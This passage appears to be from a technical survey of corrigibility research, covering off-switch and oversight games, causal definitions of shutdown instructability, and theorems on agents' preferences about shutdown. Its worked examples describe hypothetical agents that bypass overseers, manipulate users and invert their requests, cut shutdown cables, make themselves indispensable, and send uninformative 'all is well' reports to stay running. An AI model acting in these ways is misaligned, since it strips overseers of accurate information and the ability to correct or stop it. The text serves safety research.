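If the overseer sees only the first digit of her version number, the agent waits with both types of code. She lets the code run on version 2.0 and presses the off switch otherwise, for a payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the full number, the best pair of policies has the agent run code A without asking and wait only with code B, for a payoff of 4/3.

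With better information, the overseer is more willing to allow code on version 1.1, because code B is worth 3 there. If the agent still always waited, she would now allow code A on 1.1, where it is bad, and block it on 1.0, where it is good but she has to guard against the −5. If the agent instead runs code A without waiting, it gains the good case on 1.0 and loses nothing on 1.1, because she would have allowed the code there anyway.

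Making the agent *less* informed can also make it defer less. In another example, an agent helps a programmer fix bugs and can see whether her code has few, some or many. It asks her unless there are many. If it can no longer distinguish some bugs from many, it asks only when there are few. Restricting an agent's sensors therefore doesn't reliably make it more deferential.

Messages have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues let each side send one free message from a limited list before anyone acts. A longer list never lowers the best payoff, since the players can ignore the extra messages. If the agent has enough messages to report everything it sees, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which it always waits. A list that is slightly too short can make it almost never wait.

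They overlooked a tie in their example. With their numbers, the agent could do equally well by always waiting and using one message for two different observations. A small change to the payoffs removes the tie. Suppose the agent sees A₁ or A₂ with probability 1/4 each and A₃ with probability 1/2, and the overseer makes one of four equally likely observations.

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
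| B₁ | 20 | −40 | −4 |
| B₂ | −40 | 20 | −4 |
| B₃ | −40 | −40 | 6 |
| B₄ | 40 | 40 | 20 |

- With no messages, the agent always waits. She allows the action only at B₄, and the payoff is 7.5.
- With two messages, it uses one for A₁ and the other for A₂, and acts without asking at A₃. The payoff is 9.75, but the agent now asks only half the time.
- With three messages, it reports everything and always waits, for 10.75.

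With two messages, the agent can tell the overseer which of the two high-stakes cases, A₁ or A₂, she faces. Using one of the messages for A₃ as well would make it ambiguous, and acting alone at A₃ loses little. If A₁ and A₂ are made rarer and their stakes are raised to match, the share of cases in which the agent asks can be made arbitrarily small. Deference can also fall when the overseer has fewer messages to send.

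All of these optimal pairs assume an overseer who knows the agent's policy, so when the agent in the first file example waits, she can infer that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who draws no inference from the agent's waiting and decides on her own observation alone, as people often do in experiments when they can't coordinate beforehand. The unintuitive effects of information remain. In the landfill example, this overseer would press in the same cases, so the agent would still gain by bypassing her.

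Giving such an overseer more information can even lower the payoff. In one example, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the extra information leads her to block a case that she would otherwise have left to the agent's judgement. A well-meaning agent that could choose what she sees would therefore have a reason to keep her less informed. That worries me more than the bypassing, since she would also use her observations to judge whether the agent is well-meaning.

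Garber and colleagues leave open how often examples like these arise in practice. Their results apply to a single round in which asking questions carries no penalty and the agent and overseer receive the same payoff.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the choice between acting and deferring to many steps. At each step, an already trained system proposes an action. A control layer, added without changing that system, chooses whether to play the action or ask about it. At the same time, the overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee.

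| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposal goes ahead | She may keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The overseer can't override the agent when it plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

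Their main guarantee concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state. If the switch doesn't lower the agent's own expected value, it can't lower the overseer's either. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ of both policies tracks what either player gains by changing its own policy. The two values then have the form

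agent's value = Φ + (a term that depends only on the overseer's policy)

overseer's value = Φ + D, where D depends only on the agent's policy

The second assumption, called "ask-burden", is that D doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, this means the overseer gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the switch raises the agent's value by g, then Φ also rises by g, and the overseer's value rises by g plus the change in D. Since D doesn't fall, the overseer gains at least g.

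Together, the assumptions imply that the overseer gains at least as much as the agent whenever it stops asking, so they already contain most of the conclusion. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is then straightforward. They present the assumptions as specifications for designers to meet. A designer can write a shared reward, but the overseer in the landfill example worried that the agent might not pursue it.

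A weaker guarantee holds when the players' rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward stays within κ of a common reward at every step, a switch that benefits the agent lowers the overseer's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, or 400 times κ. Small disagreements can add up over a long task, so the bound may offer little protection.

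Overman and Bayati also consider a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, some safe pair uses the least oversight. Neither player can then reduce oversight by changing only its own policy without making the pair unsafe. The designer must specify in advance which actions are unsafe in each state.

One test of the design used a grid where the system's route ran through lava that its designers had added after its initial training. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but knew nothing about the goal, and it corrected the system by choosing a random safe move. Once both players had been trained, the system asked and the overseer oversaw in about 28% of steps, and the system reached its goal without entering the lava.

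A second test used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't make clear which guests. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to play the agent and the overseer. On tasks held back from training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The test shows that two learners can coordinate on a shared reward, but the designers had built the risks into the tasks and rewards. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to later work.

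### Private information on both sides

Both players in the Oversight Game see the same state. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the agent's choice to play or ask and the overseer's choice to trust or oversee, but only the agent knows how good its proposal is, and only the overseer knows how much she values each result.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot arm proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The operator on the floor can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so on her information its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would let it go ahead.

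The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her minding such accidents. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and overseeing doesn't lower it. If she treats a question as uninformative, she will trust the robot even when it asks. The robot foresees this, so it goes ahead with the grasp without asking to avoid the loss of 100, although it knows about the bracket and shares her payoff.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard. A question then tells her that the bracket is failing, and she stops the grasp. Tong's corollary for the binary off-switch case gives the condition. Let b be the probability that she is the type who is harmed by a hazard. The best pair has the agent ask about hazardous proposals, and that type of overseer stop them, if and only if

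b > (cost of asking)/(harm − cost of overseeing)

In the example, the threshold is 100/840, or about 0.12. With b = 0.5, the average gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

The corollary assumes that each side has only two types, that the two sides' types are independent, and that the other type of overseer never prefers a shutdown. The harm must also exceed the two costs combined. The overseer's initial estimate of the hazard doesn't appear in the threshold, because the agent's question reveals the hazard. If she ignores what the question means, she oversees only when that estimate exceeds 430/1,270, or about 34%. In the range of cases between these two policies, the agent knows about the harm, a shutdown would help, and nobody stops the action.

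A robot that asked before *every* grasp would be no better. Its questions would carry no information, so she would still estimate the value at 49 and let the hazardous grasp go ahead. They would also lose 100 by asking. Complete deference protects her here only if the robot can tell her what it has seen. This weakens the case for the always-wait rule. In the landfill example, that rule at least blocked the harmful case, because the overseer's own information was enough to make her press.

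If the same hidden fault persists over repeated rounds, she discovers it after about 1.1 hazardous grasps on average, because each has a 90% chance of causing an accident that a sound shelf could never cause. Each of these grasps has an expected value of −840. The robot can help her learn sooner by asking even though she will trust it this time, because the question changes her belief for the next round. Asking this way beats never asking if b exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor, or about 0.13 with a factor of 0.9. Tong doesn't find the best policy over many rounds, and leaves open cases in which the two sides' private information is correlated.

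### One-round corrigible assistance

The overseer can also be the one with private information, when she knows the goal and the agent must infer it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) calls an agent corrigible if the overseer can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at the start. The paper's game does not include shutdown, so the definition covers only changes of goal.

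Their example is a shape made of four blocks, two of which are already in a stack. In shape A, both remaining blocks go at the side. In shape B, one goes at the side and one on top. The overseer places the third block and the agent places the fourth. A "literal" agent assumes that she places her block as if she were working alone. For shape A, she would have to place it at the side. For shape B, either place would do, so she would choose the side half the time. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under A, and if the agent's initial probability for A is b, its new probability is

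2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the agent still expects B and puts its block on top. If she puts hers on top instead, the agent puts its own at the side. Both sequences produce shape B. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing she does can produce shape A. Making the agent assume she is more rational doesn't help, since it already treats her as fully rational.

A "pragmatic" agent assumes that she chooses her block knowing that a literal agent will interpret it. The literal agent in this calculation makes occasional mistakes, so her choice always affects the odds of its next move. The side is better if she wants A, and the top is better if she wants B, because a block on top makes the literal agent sure that she wants B. The pragmatic agent therefore reads a block at the side as A and a block on top as B, as long as it already gave A some chance, however small.

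Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair in action-separable games when both players are fully rational. In these games, the overseer's best signals for different goals never overlap, and sending them does not lower her payoff. If one action is the best signal for several goals, the agent can only narrow the list of possible goals.

The signal also works only if she knows that she is sending one. Other researchers have questioned pragmatic agents because the agents' success may depend on whether people mean to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such an agent gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. In their own example, she can steer the pragmatic agent to either shape, but she may also do so by accident. Suppose she wants A with probability 0.25 and places her block without thinking about the agent. The literal agent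 always builds B, so it is wrong 25% of the time. The pragmatic agent builds A whenever she uses the side, which she does half the time when she wants B, so it is wrong 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the time.

Steering an agent in this way also differs from having it defer. Once the overseer's move has revealed the goal, the agent knows everything relevant that she knows, so by Garber and colleagues' result it doesn't need to wait for her permission. An agent can be fully corrigible in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's sense without ever letting her decide whether to stop it.

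## Causal diagrams: obedience, vigilance and caution

In the models with private information, an agent could earn the best possible payoff for its overseer while bypassing her half the time. Carey and Everitt wanted a definition of human control that an agent couldn't meet just by earning a good payoff. They define control over shutdown by an agent's behaviour and its consequences, regardless of what the agent believes or maximises, and then check which designs meet the definition. The definition requires a precise account of what would have happened if the overseer had asked the agent to stop, which they give using causal diagrams.

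### Variables, arrows and interventions

A structural causal influence model is a finite decision model in which the modeller also writes down what causes what. Building one takes four steps.

1. List the variables and the values each can take. The agent sets the decision variables, the utility variables are numbers that measure how well things went, and the remaining variables describe the world.
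2. For each decision, list the variables that the agent can observe when it decides.
3. For every other variable, write a function that computes its value from earlier variables and a random input of its own. The random inputs are independent of one another.
4. Draw an arrow into each variable from every variable that its function uses, and into each decision from everything the agent observes. The arrows must not form a loop.

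The decisions have no functions until someone chooses a policy, which gives each decision a rule. The random inputs then determine everything else.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that its developers have trained to keep people talking. Some users value the conversation and some don't. Their model has six variables:

- L is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if not, with equal probability.
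- M is the chatbot's first decision, 1 if it manipulates the user and 0 if it doesn't.
- H is the user's request, 0 for "shut down" and 1 for "carry on". Without manipulation H equals L, and with manipulation it is the opposite of L.
- O is the chatbot's second decision, 0 to stop and 1 to continue.
- S is 0 if the chatbot has shut down and 1 if it hasn't. Here it always equals O.
- U is the user's utility, S × (2L − 1). Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0.

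The expression do(H = 0) means replacing the function for H with the constant 0 and leaving every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that H is 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate, a user who asks it to shut down must dislike the conversation, so the probability that L is 1 given H = 0 is zero. Under do(H = 0), it is as if a passer-by had typed the request, so the request carries no information about the user and the probability that L is 1 stays at one half.

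### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt call a model a shutdown problem if it contains a chain of influence

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

with any number of other variables in between. D₁ and D₂ are the agent's decisions before and after the request, H is the overseer's request, S is the shutdown event and U is the overseer's utility. In the chatbot model, M plays the part of D₁ and O the part of D₂.

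The decision to obey (D₂) and shutdown itself (S) are separate variables because either can happen without the other. The warehouse agent with the quick forklift software can choose to stop while its forklifts keep driving. Shutdown (S = 0) requires the agent's subagents to stop too, so in this case D₂ = 0 but S ≠ 0. An overseer can also shut the agent down by pulling the plug, whatever the agent decides, and the modeller represents this with an arrow from H directly to S.

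The overseer can follow any rule, because her request is a variable set by a function, like the others in the model. The off-switch game assumed that she was rational, or irrational in a particular way. The model also includes her utility, U. Soares and colleagues' model had only the two utility functions that designers give the agent, so one could use it to work out what the agent would do, but not whether this was good for anybody.

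A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0, where 0 stands for a neutral result. The modeller can move the zero point by adding a constant to U.

### Three conditions and the loopholes they close

An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

so that a shutdown request, however it came about, is certain to result in shutdown. The weaker condition, obedience on distribution, is P(S ≠ 0 and H = 0) = 0, meaning that the agent never carries on after a request that really occurs. Suppose the warehouse agent has cut the button's cable and keeps its overseer so contented that she never presses it. This agent is obedient on distribution, because there are no requests for it to ignore. The "do" in the full definition closes this loophole, since pressing the button would have no effect.

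Obedience is little use if the overseer doesn't know when to ask. Write x for her information, meaning the values of everything that her request depends on, and U_off for her utility if an intervention shuts the agent down. She is vigilant if

E[U | x] < E[U_off | x] implies H = 0

A vigilant overseer asks for shutdown whenever, given her information, the agent's policy would leave her worse off than stopping it. She may also ask when she doesn't need to. An agent ensures vigilance if its overseer is vigilant with probability 1. This condition rules out an agent that would obey any shutdown request but lies to its overseer to prevent one.

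An agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the warehouse agent rewires the freezers so that they fail when it is off. The overseer now loses 5 by letting it run and 20 by stopping it, so even a vigilant overseer leaves it running. Caution closes this loophole by requiring

E[U_off] ≥ 0

Each of these three agents meets two of the conditions and harms the overseer by breaking the third:

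| Agent | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Value of stopping | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | −10 |
| Hides the harm it does with false reports | Yes | No | Yes | 0 | −10 |
| Rewires the freezers | Yes | Yes | No | −20 | −5 |

A policy that meets all three conditions is shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt call it weakly shutdown instructable if it is obedient only on distribution.

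They prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Suppose there were some information x on which the policy left the overseer worse off than stopping. Because she is vigilant, she would ask for shutdown. Because the agent is obedient, it would stop. She would then get exactly what stopping yields, so the policy couldn't have left her worse off. The policy is therefore at least as good as stopping whatever she knows, and averaging over everything she might know gives

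E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution. The argument uses only requests that really occur, so weak instructability also guarantees a benefit.

The guarantee holds only on average, because caution is defined as an average. Suppose stopping the agent is worth 10 on half of all nights and −8 on the other half. The average is 1, so the agent is cautious. If letting it run on one of the −8 nights is worth −7, a vigilant overseer won't stop it, because stopping it would be worse. Her overall average is still positive, but she takes a loss of 7 on half of all nights.

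The guarantee also holds for some useless agents. For example, an agent that always shuts itself down immediately is shutdown instructable as long as stopping does no harm.

### Two chatbots with the same score

The chatbot can manipulate the user or respect her, and then obey her request or do the opposite:

| Before the request | After the request | User values the chat | User doesn't | Expected utility |
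|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Obey | Continues: 1 | Stops: 0 | 1/2 |
| Respect | Invert | Stops: 0 | Continues: −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate | Obey | Stops: 0 | Continues: −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate | Invert | Continues: 1 | Stops: 0 | 1/2 |

The chatbot that manipulates its users and then inverts their requests serves them exactly as well as the one that respects and obeys them. It tricks each user into asking for the wrong thing, works out from the request what she really wants, and does that.

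Only respect-and-obey is shutdown instructable. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot keeps talking under do(H = 0), so it isn't obedient. Its users count as vigilant even though they send the wrong request, because vigilance requires them to request shutdown only where the chatbot's actual policy leaves them worse off than stopping, and this policy never does. Obedience is therefore the only one of the three conditions the chatbot fails.

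### Doing what she wants without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt compare it with a property they call shutdown alignment, which lets the agent decide for itself when it ought to stop:

E[U | x] < E[U_off | x] implies P(S = 0 | x) = 1

Shutdown alignment is the vigilance formula with the agent's shutdown in place of the overseer's request. A shutdown-aligned agent might infer the overseer's preferences from earlier dealings with her and switch itself off before she says anything. Shutdown alignment and caution together guarantee a benefit, by the same proof without the step about her request.

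Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, because the user asks the agent to stop when she needs to and the agent obeys. The converse is false, because manipulate-and-invert is shutdown aligned but not shutdown instructable. It stops for every user who wants it to stop, but does so by disobeying them.

Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable. The agent must be cautious, its decision must determine whether it shuts down, and it must not shut down in every case. It must also be uncertain enough about the overseer's values that stopping might be the better option whenever she asks for shutdown or isn't vigilant. If the agent can't rule out that she is right to ask, it has to comply to be sure of stopping whenever it should.

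The printed version of the uncertainty condition is too strong to support much of this. It requires that, if a request ever has a positive probability, stopping might be better *whatever* the agent observes. A shutdown-aligned agent would then have to stop in every case, which another condition forbids. So the theorem as printed covers only agents that nobody ever asks to stop. The verbal argument works better if the condition applies separately to each possible observation. The agent must then stop if it is uncertain after a request, but it may continue if it is told to carry on.

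### If the overseer changes her mind

The two chatbots with equal scores differ in what happens when the user starts to want something else. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that this difference is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. He called an agent non-obstructive if it would not get in people's way, whichever of various goals they turned out to have. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to make an agent non-obstructive.

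Carey and Everitt turn the idea into a definition by keeping the agent's policy fixed and replacing the overseer's utility function and the way she makes requests. The policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after each one, the overseer's expected utility is at least as high as it would be with the agent off (E[U] ≥ E[U_off]). For example, if a user who disliked the chatbot comes to like it and so stops asking it to shut down, the chatbot should then be at least as good for her as one that is off.

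An agent that always shuts itself down meets this condition for every change, because E[U] and E[U_off] are then equal. An agent that sometimes carries on can't meet it for every change, because the overseer might come to hate what it does and also stop paying attention. Theorem 14 therefore considers only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the overseer stays vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. For these changes, a policy is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

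One direction follows from the earlier proof. Changing her values or habits doesn't affect what the agent does under do(H = 0), so the agent remains obedient. She remains vigilant by assumption, and obedience and vigilance together imply E[U] ≥ E[U_off].

For the other direction, suppose the agent would ignore a request in some situation, even one where the overseer would currently never make it. Carey and Everitt change the overseer so that she does make the request there and suffers an enormous loss when the agent ignores it. If she instead has a lapse of vigilance, they attach the loss to the agent's failure to stop during the lapse. Either way, she would have been better off without the agent. They therefore require full obedience, because an agent that is obedient only on distribution may fail as soon as the overseer has a new reason to ask.

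Manipulate-and-invert fails this test. Suppose the user now cares only about whether the chatbot does as she asks, getting 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot always does the opposite, so she gets −1. A chatbot that was off would give her 0 on average, because half of her requests are for shutdown.

| Property | Overseer's average is at least 0 | At least as good as stopping after any vigilance-preserving change |
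|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Yes | Yes |
| Weak shutdown instructability | Yes | Not always |
| Shutdown alignment with caution | Yes | Not always |
| Obedience and vigilance without caution | Not always | Yes |

The agent that rewires the freezers belongs in the last row. It is non-obstructive because letting it run is always better than stopping it, but the overseer would have been better off if it had never touched the freezers. Dennis's suggestion is therefore only partly right, because an agent can be non-obstructive without being cautious.

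### Which designs qualify

Carey and Everitt then ask what three earlier designs, and a new one of their own, would need in order to satisfy these definitions.

| Design | What it can guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Planning as if no request will come must leave the overseer vigilant and the agent able to stop; both requests must be possible; stopping must never do expected harm |
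| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The best policy by its own score must ensure vigilance and be cautious; some obedient policy must exist |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Shutdown alignment | The agent must learn the overseer's values exactly, control its own shutdown and know what she knows; she must never request a shutdown she doesn't need |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some policy must meet all three conditions, and the designers must be able to check them |

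For the two indifference methods, the guarantee also assumes that the agent loses enough utility if it keeps running after a shutdown request. In both rows, the guarantee depends mostly on the vigilance requirement, and neither method ensures that the agent meets it.

According to *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its expected utility by influencing that variable. This requires a path in the causal diagram from the agent's decision to the variable and on to the agent's utility. Both indifference methods make the agent plan as if D₁ had no effect on H, which cuts the path and removes the incentive to control the request. But the agent may still influence the request as a side effect of pursuing something else. In the appendix's example, manipulation raises the agent's normal reward, and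 agents built on either method influence the request in this way.

A diagram can test for an incentive only if the modeller knows which arrows to draw. Even then, the chain of arrows shows only that the agent might have the incentive, though its absence rules the incentive out. Carey adds that the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and that finding out requires the actual numbers.

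The appendix also has an example in which CIRL fails. An overseer prefers one of three options, A, B or C, and reports her preference to the agent. Manipulating her has some value in itself, but it shifts her report by one place. In one model she names the option after her preferred one in the cycle A, B, C, and in another she names the option before it. An agent that is confident about the direction of the shift manipulates her and then corrects for it.

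Suppose the right option is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and stopping 0, and manipulation adds 0.5. If the agent is 90% sure of the direction, it expects 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.3 from manipulating the overseer and only 1 from leaving her alone and doing as she asks. If it has the direction wrong, an overseer who wants A says B, and the agent gives her C. She then gets −0.5, which is less than the 0 from stopping. Leaving her alone would have been worth 1 in both models. Carey and Everitt's printed payoffs for this example don't fully match their formulas, but the failure doesn't depend on those payoffs.

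The paper's own design maximises a task reward R over only those policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If any such policy exists, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. The proof is a single line because the algorithm requires the set of qualifying policies to be known already.

That assumption is the main difficulty, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge. The formulas for vigilance and caution both contain U, the overseer's true utility function. Designers who knew U could build an agent that maximised it and would have little need for a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility because designers may get the utility function wrong.

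The definitions may still be useful as a target for methods that don't need U. To help the overseer stay vigilant, developers could have AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. Interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, might also detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. This would discourage the agent from rewiring freezers, and nobody would have to specify what freezers are worth. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

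Obedience doesn't involve anybody's values, but the designers still have to define shutdown. Cutting the power works for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless for one that has passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

### What a behavioural definition can miss

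Soares and colleagues' second requirement was that a corrigible agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its overseer. Because an attempt involves an intention, formalizing this requirement directly would need a formal account of intent. Shutdown instructability is easier to test because it refers only to what the agent does and what results.

This advantage is clearest for obedience. A tester who sends shutdown requests at random times is almost literally carrying out do(H = 0). But no number of trials can establish that the probability of obeying is exactly 1. An agent that ignores one request in a hundred would still obey 300 random requests in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testing vigilance and caution is harder, because the tester has to know what continuing and stopping are worth to the overseer.

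Whether a policy meets the definition also depends on the overseer. Suppose the warehouse agent sends accurate but highly technical reports. The day manager understands them and asks for shutdown when she should, while the night clerk files them unread. The same policy is then shutdown instructable with the manager but not with the clerk. This seems unavoidable in a definition that guarantees a benefit, since an obedient agent can't protect an overseer who never asks it to shut down.

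The definition's dependence on how much the overseer knows is more troubling. Carey and Everitt claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information, but their formula supports a weaker claim. Suppose running the agent tonight is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and stopping it is worth 0. The agent knows which case it is in.

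- If it tells her, she stops it in the bad case and gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.
- If it reports every night that all is well, its report carries no information. On what she knows, running it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so she counts as vigilant without asking for shutdown.

The lying agent is obedient and cautious and its overseer is vigilant, so it is shutdown instructable. Its lies keep it running on 30% of nights when she would have stopped it, and her average payoff is 3 lower than it would be with an honest agent. Shutdown instructability still guarantees that she does no worse than with no agent, but it doesn't guarantee that she has the information she needs to use her control well.

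Carey and Everitt accept that the definition permits manipulation about matters other than shutdown. An agent might influence the overseer's mood or preferences, or her instructions on other subjects. It might even manipulate her into being vigilant. In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 to the overseer and the manipulation loses her 30, letting the agent run is worth 70, so a vigilant overseer has no reason to stop it.

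They give two reasons for tolerating this. First, the main worry about powerful agents in a shutdown problem is manipulation aimed at avoiding shutdown, which they believe the definition covers. Second, any other manipulation must bring enough benefit to outweigh it, or a vigilant overseer would shut the agent down. The second reason is sound for a single decision when U includes all the consequences. It is less reassuring if the overseer grants the extra computing power today and its effects arrive after the period the model covers, because she would not have counted those effects when she decided to let the agent run.

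## Preferences about being shut down, complete and incomplete

Thornley starts from an agent's preferences, while Carey and Everitt define control by what the agent does, whatever its preferences. *The shutdown problem* assumes only some innocuous-looking conditions on those preferences, unlike the 2015 theorems of Soares and colleagues, which were about particular ways of combining two utility functions. Thornley proves that an agent meeting the conditions will often try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed. An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must therefore violate at least one of the conditions, so designers can look for a condition that a useful agent could do without.

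A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several trajectories, based on the agent's own beliefs.

### Three theorems

Suppose the warehouse agent thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the overseer will press the button. It can leave that chance unchanged, lower it to 0.1, or raise it to 0.9. Thornley calls this a shutdown-influencing state if the agent's choice affects the chance of a press but not what happens after a press or without one.

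The First Theorem has six conditions:

- Option set independence: whether the agent prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Backward induction: it predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
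- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
- Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers to move probability from Y to X.

According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and will reliably cause it to be pressed if it prefers to shut down.

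1. By backward induction, the agent sees leaving the button alone as a 0.4 chance of shutting down and a 0.6 chance of carrying on. Preventing a press is a 0.1 chance of shutting down, and causing one is a 0.9 chance.
2. Carrying on after preventing a press differs from carrying on after leaving the button alone only in how the agent treated the button. It doesn't care about that, so it can treat the two as the same prospect. The same goes for shutting down.
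3. By better chances, an agent that prefers carrying on wants the smallest chance of shutting down, so it prevents a press. An agent that prefers shutting down wants the largest chance, so it causes one.

The strength of the preference doesn't matter, because tampering is free in this state.

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between continuing and shutting down. The Second Theorem shows that useful agents will often have such a preference if their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries they either prefer one or are indifferent. The theorem also assumes transitivity and option set independence. If an agent that meets these conditions lacks a preference between X and Y, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. By transitivity, it then prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X.

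In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown. For either shutdown time, it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each of the 6 short trajectories with each of the 6 long ones gives 36 pairs. Since the agent isn't indifferent between any two long trajectories, it can be indifferent between each short one and at most one long one. So it lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30. In each of those 30, it has a reason to interfere with a button that decides between the two trajectories.

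The First Theorem arguably makes tampering too easy. In practice, tampering takes time and energy, and designers might train the agent to dislike it. The Third Theorem accounts for the time and energy by adding minimal patience, the condition that in at least one case the agent gives up some utility at an earlier step to get more at a later one.

Write ⟨5, 5⟩ for a trajectory in which the warehouse agent gets 5 tonight and 5 tomorrow. Suppose it prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, and ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩, so it will give up 1 tonight for 3 tomorrow. If the overseer presses the button after tonight's work, the result is ⟨5, shutdown⟩. By completeness, there are only two possibilities:

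- The agent likes ⟨5, 5⟩ at least as much as ⟨5, shutdown⟩. It then prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it will give up 1 tonight to prevent tomorrow's shutdown.
- The agent prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩. It then prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩, so it will give up 1 tonight to cause the shutdown.

A more patient agent will give up more to avoid being shut down. If continuing to run is worth 10 units of utility tomorrow and shutting down is worth 0, an agent that gives tomorrow's utility half weight will give up as much as 5 units tonight to avoid shutdown, while one that gives it full weight will give up as much as 10. Patience also makes agents useful, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and weaker resistance to shutdown.

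Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike tampering would solve this. An agent could tamper with a shutdown button in many ways, and engineers can't yet predict or explain the behaviour of trained systems well, so they would have trouble confirming that the dislike was general and strong enough.

### Dropping completeness

Most of the conditions are hard to give up. An agent that violated the backward induction condition wouldn't think even one step ahead, and one that violated the better chances condition would hardly be able to act sensibly under uncertainty. Utility indifference violates option set independence. In Thornley's example, an agent is indifferent between surviving with a utility of 1 and shutting down. If surviving with a utility of 2 becomes possible, the agent's compensation for shutting down rises, and it prefers shutting down to surviving with a utility of 1. But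 utility indifference has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

The theorems depend most on the premise of completeness. In the Second Theorem, it means that an agent with no preference between two options must value them exactly equally. In the Third, it means that the agent must have a preference about shutdown. The First Theorem doesn't list completeness as a premise, but it applies only to agents that already have a preference about shutdown.

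An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap between two options, which means it neither prefers one nor rates them as equal. A gap differs from indifference in how the agent responds when one option improves slightly. Someone indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent, but a person who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter will usually still be undecided if carpenters' pay goes up by a cent.

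Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferential gaps about when they shut down. Such an agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories in which it shuts down at different times.
2. It has a preference between many pairs in which it shuts down at the same time.

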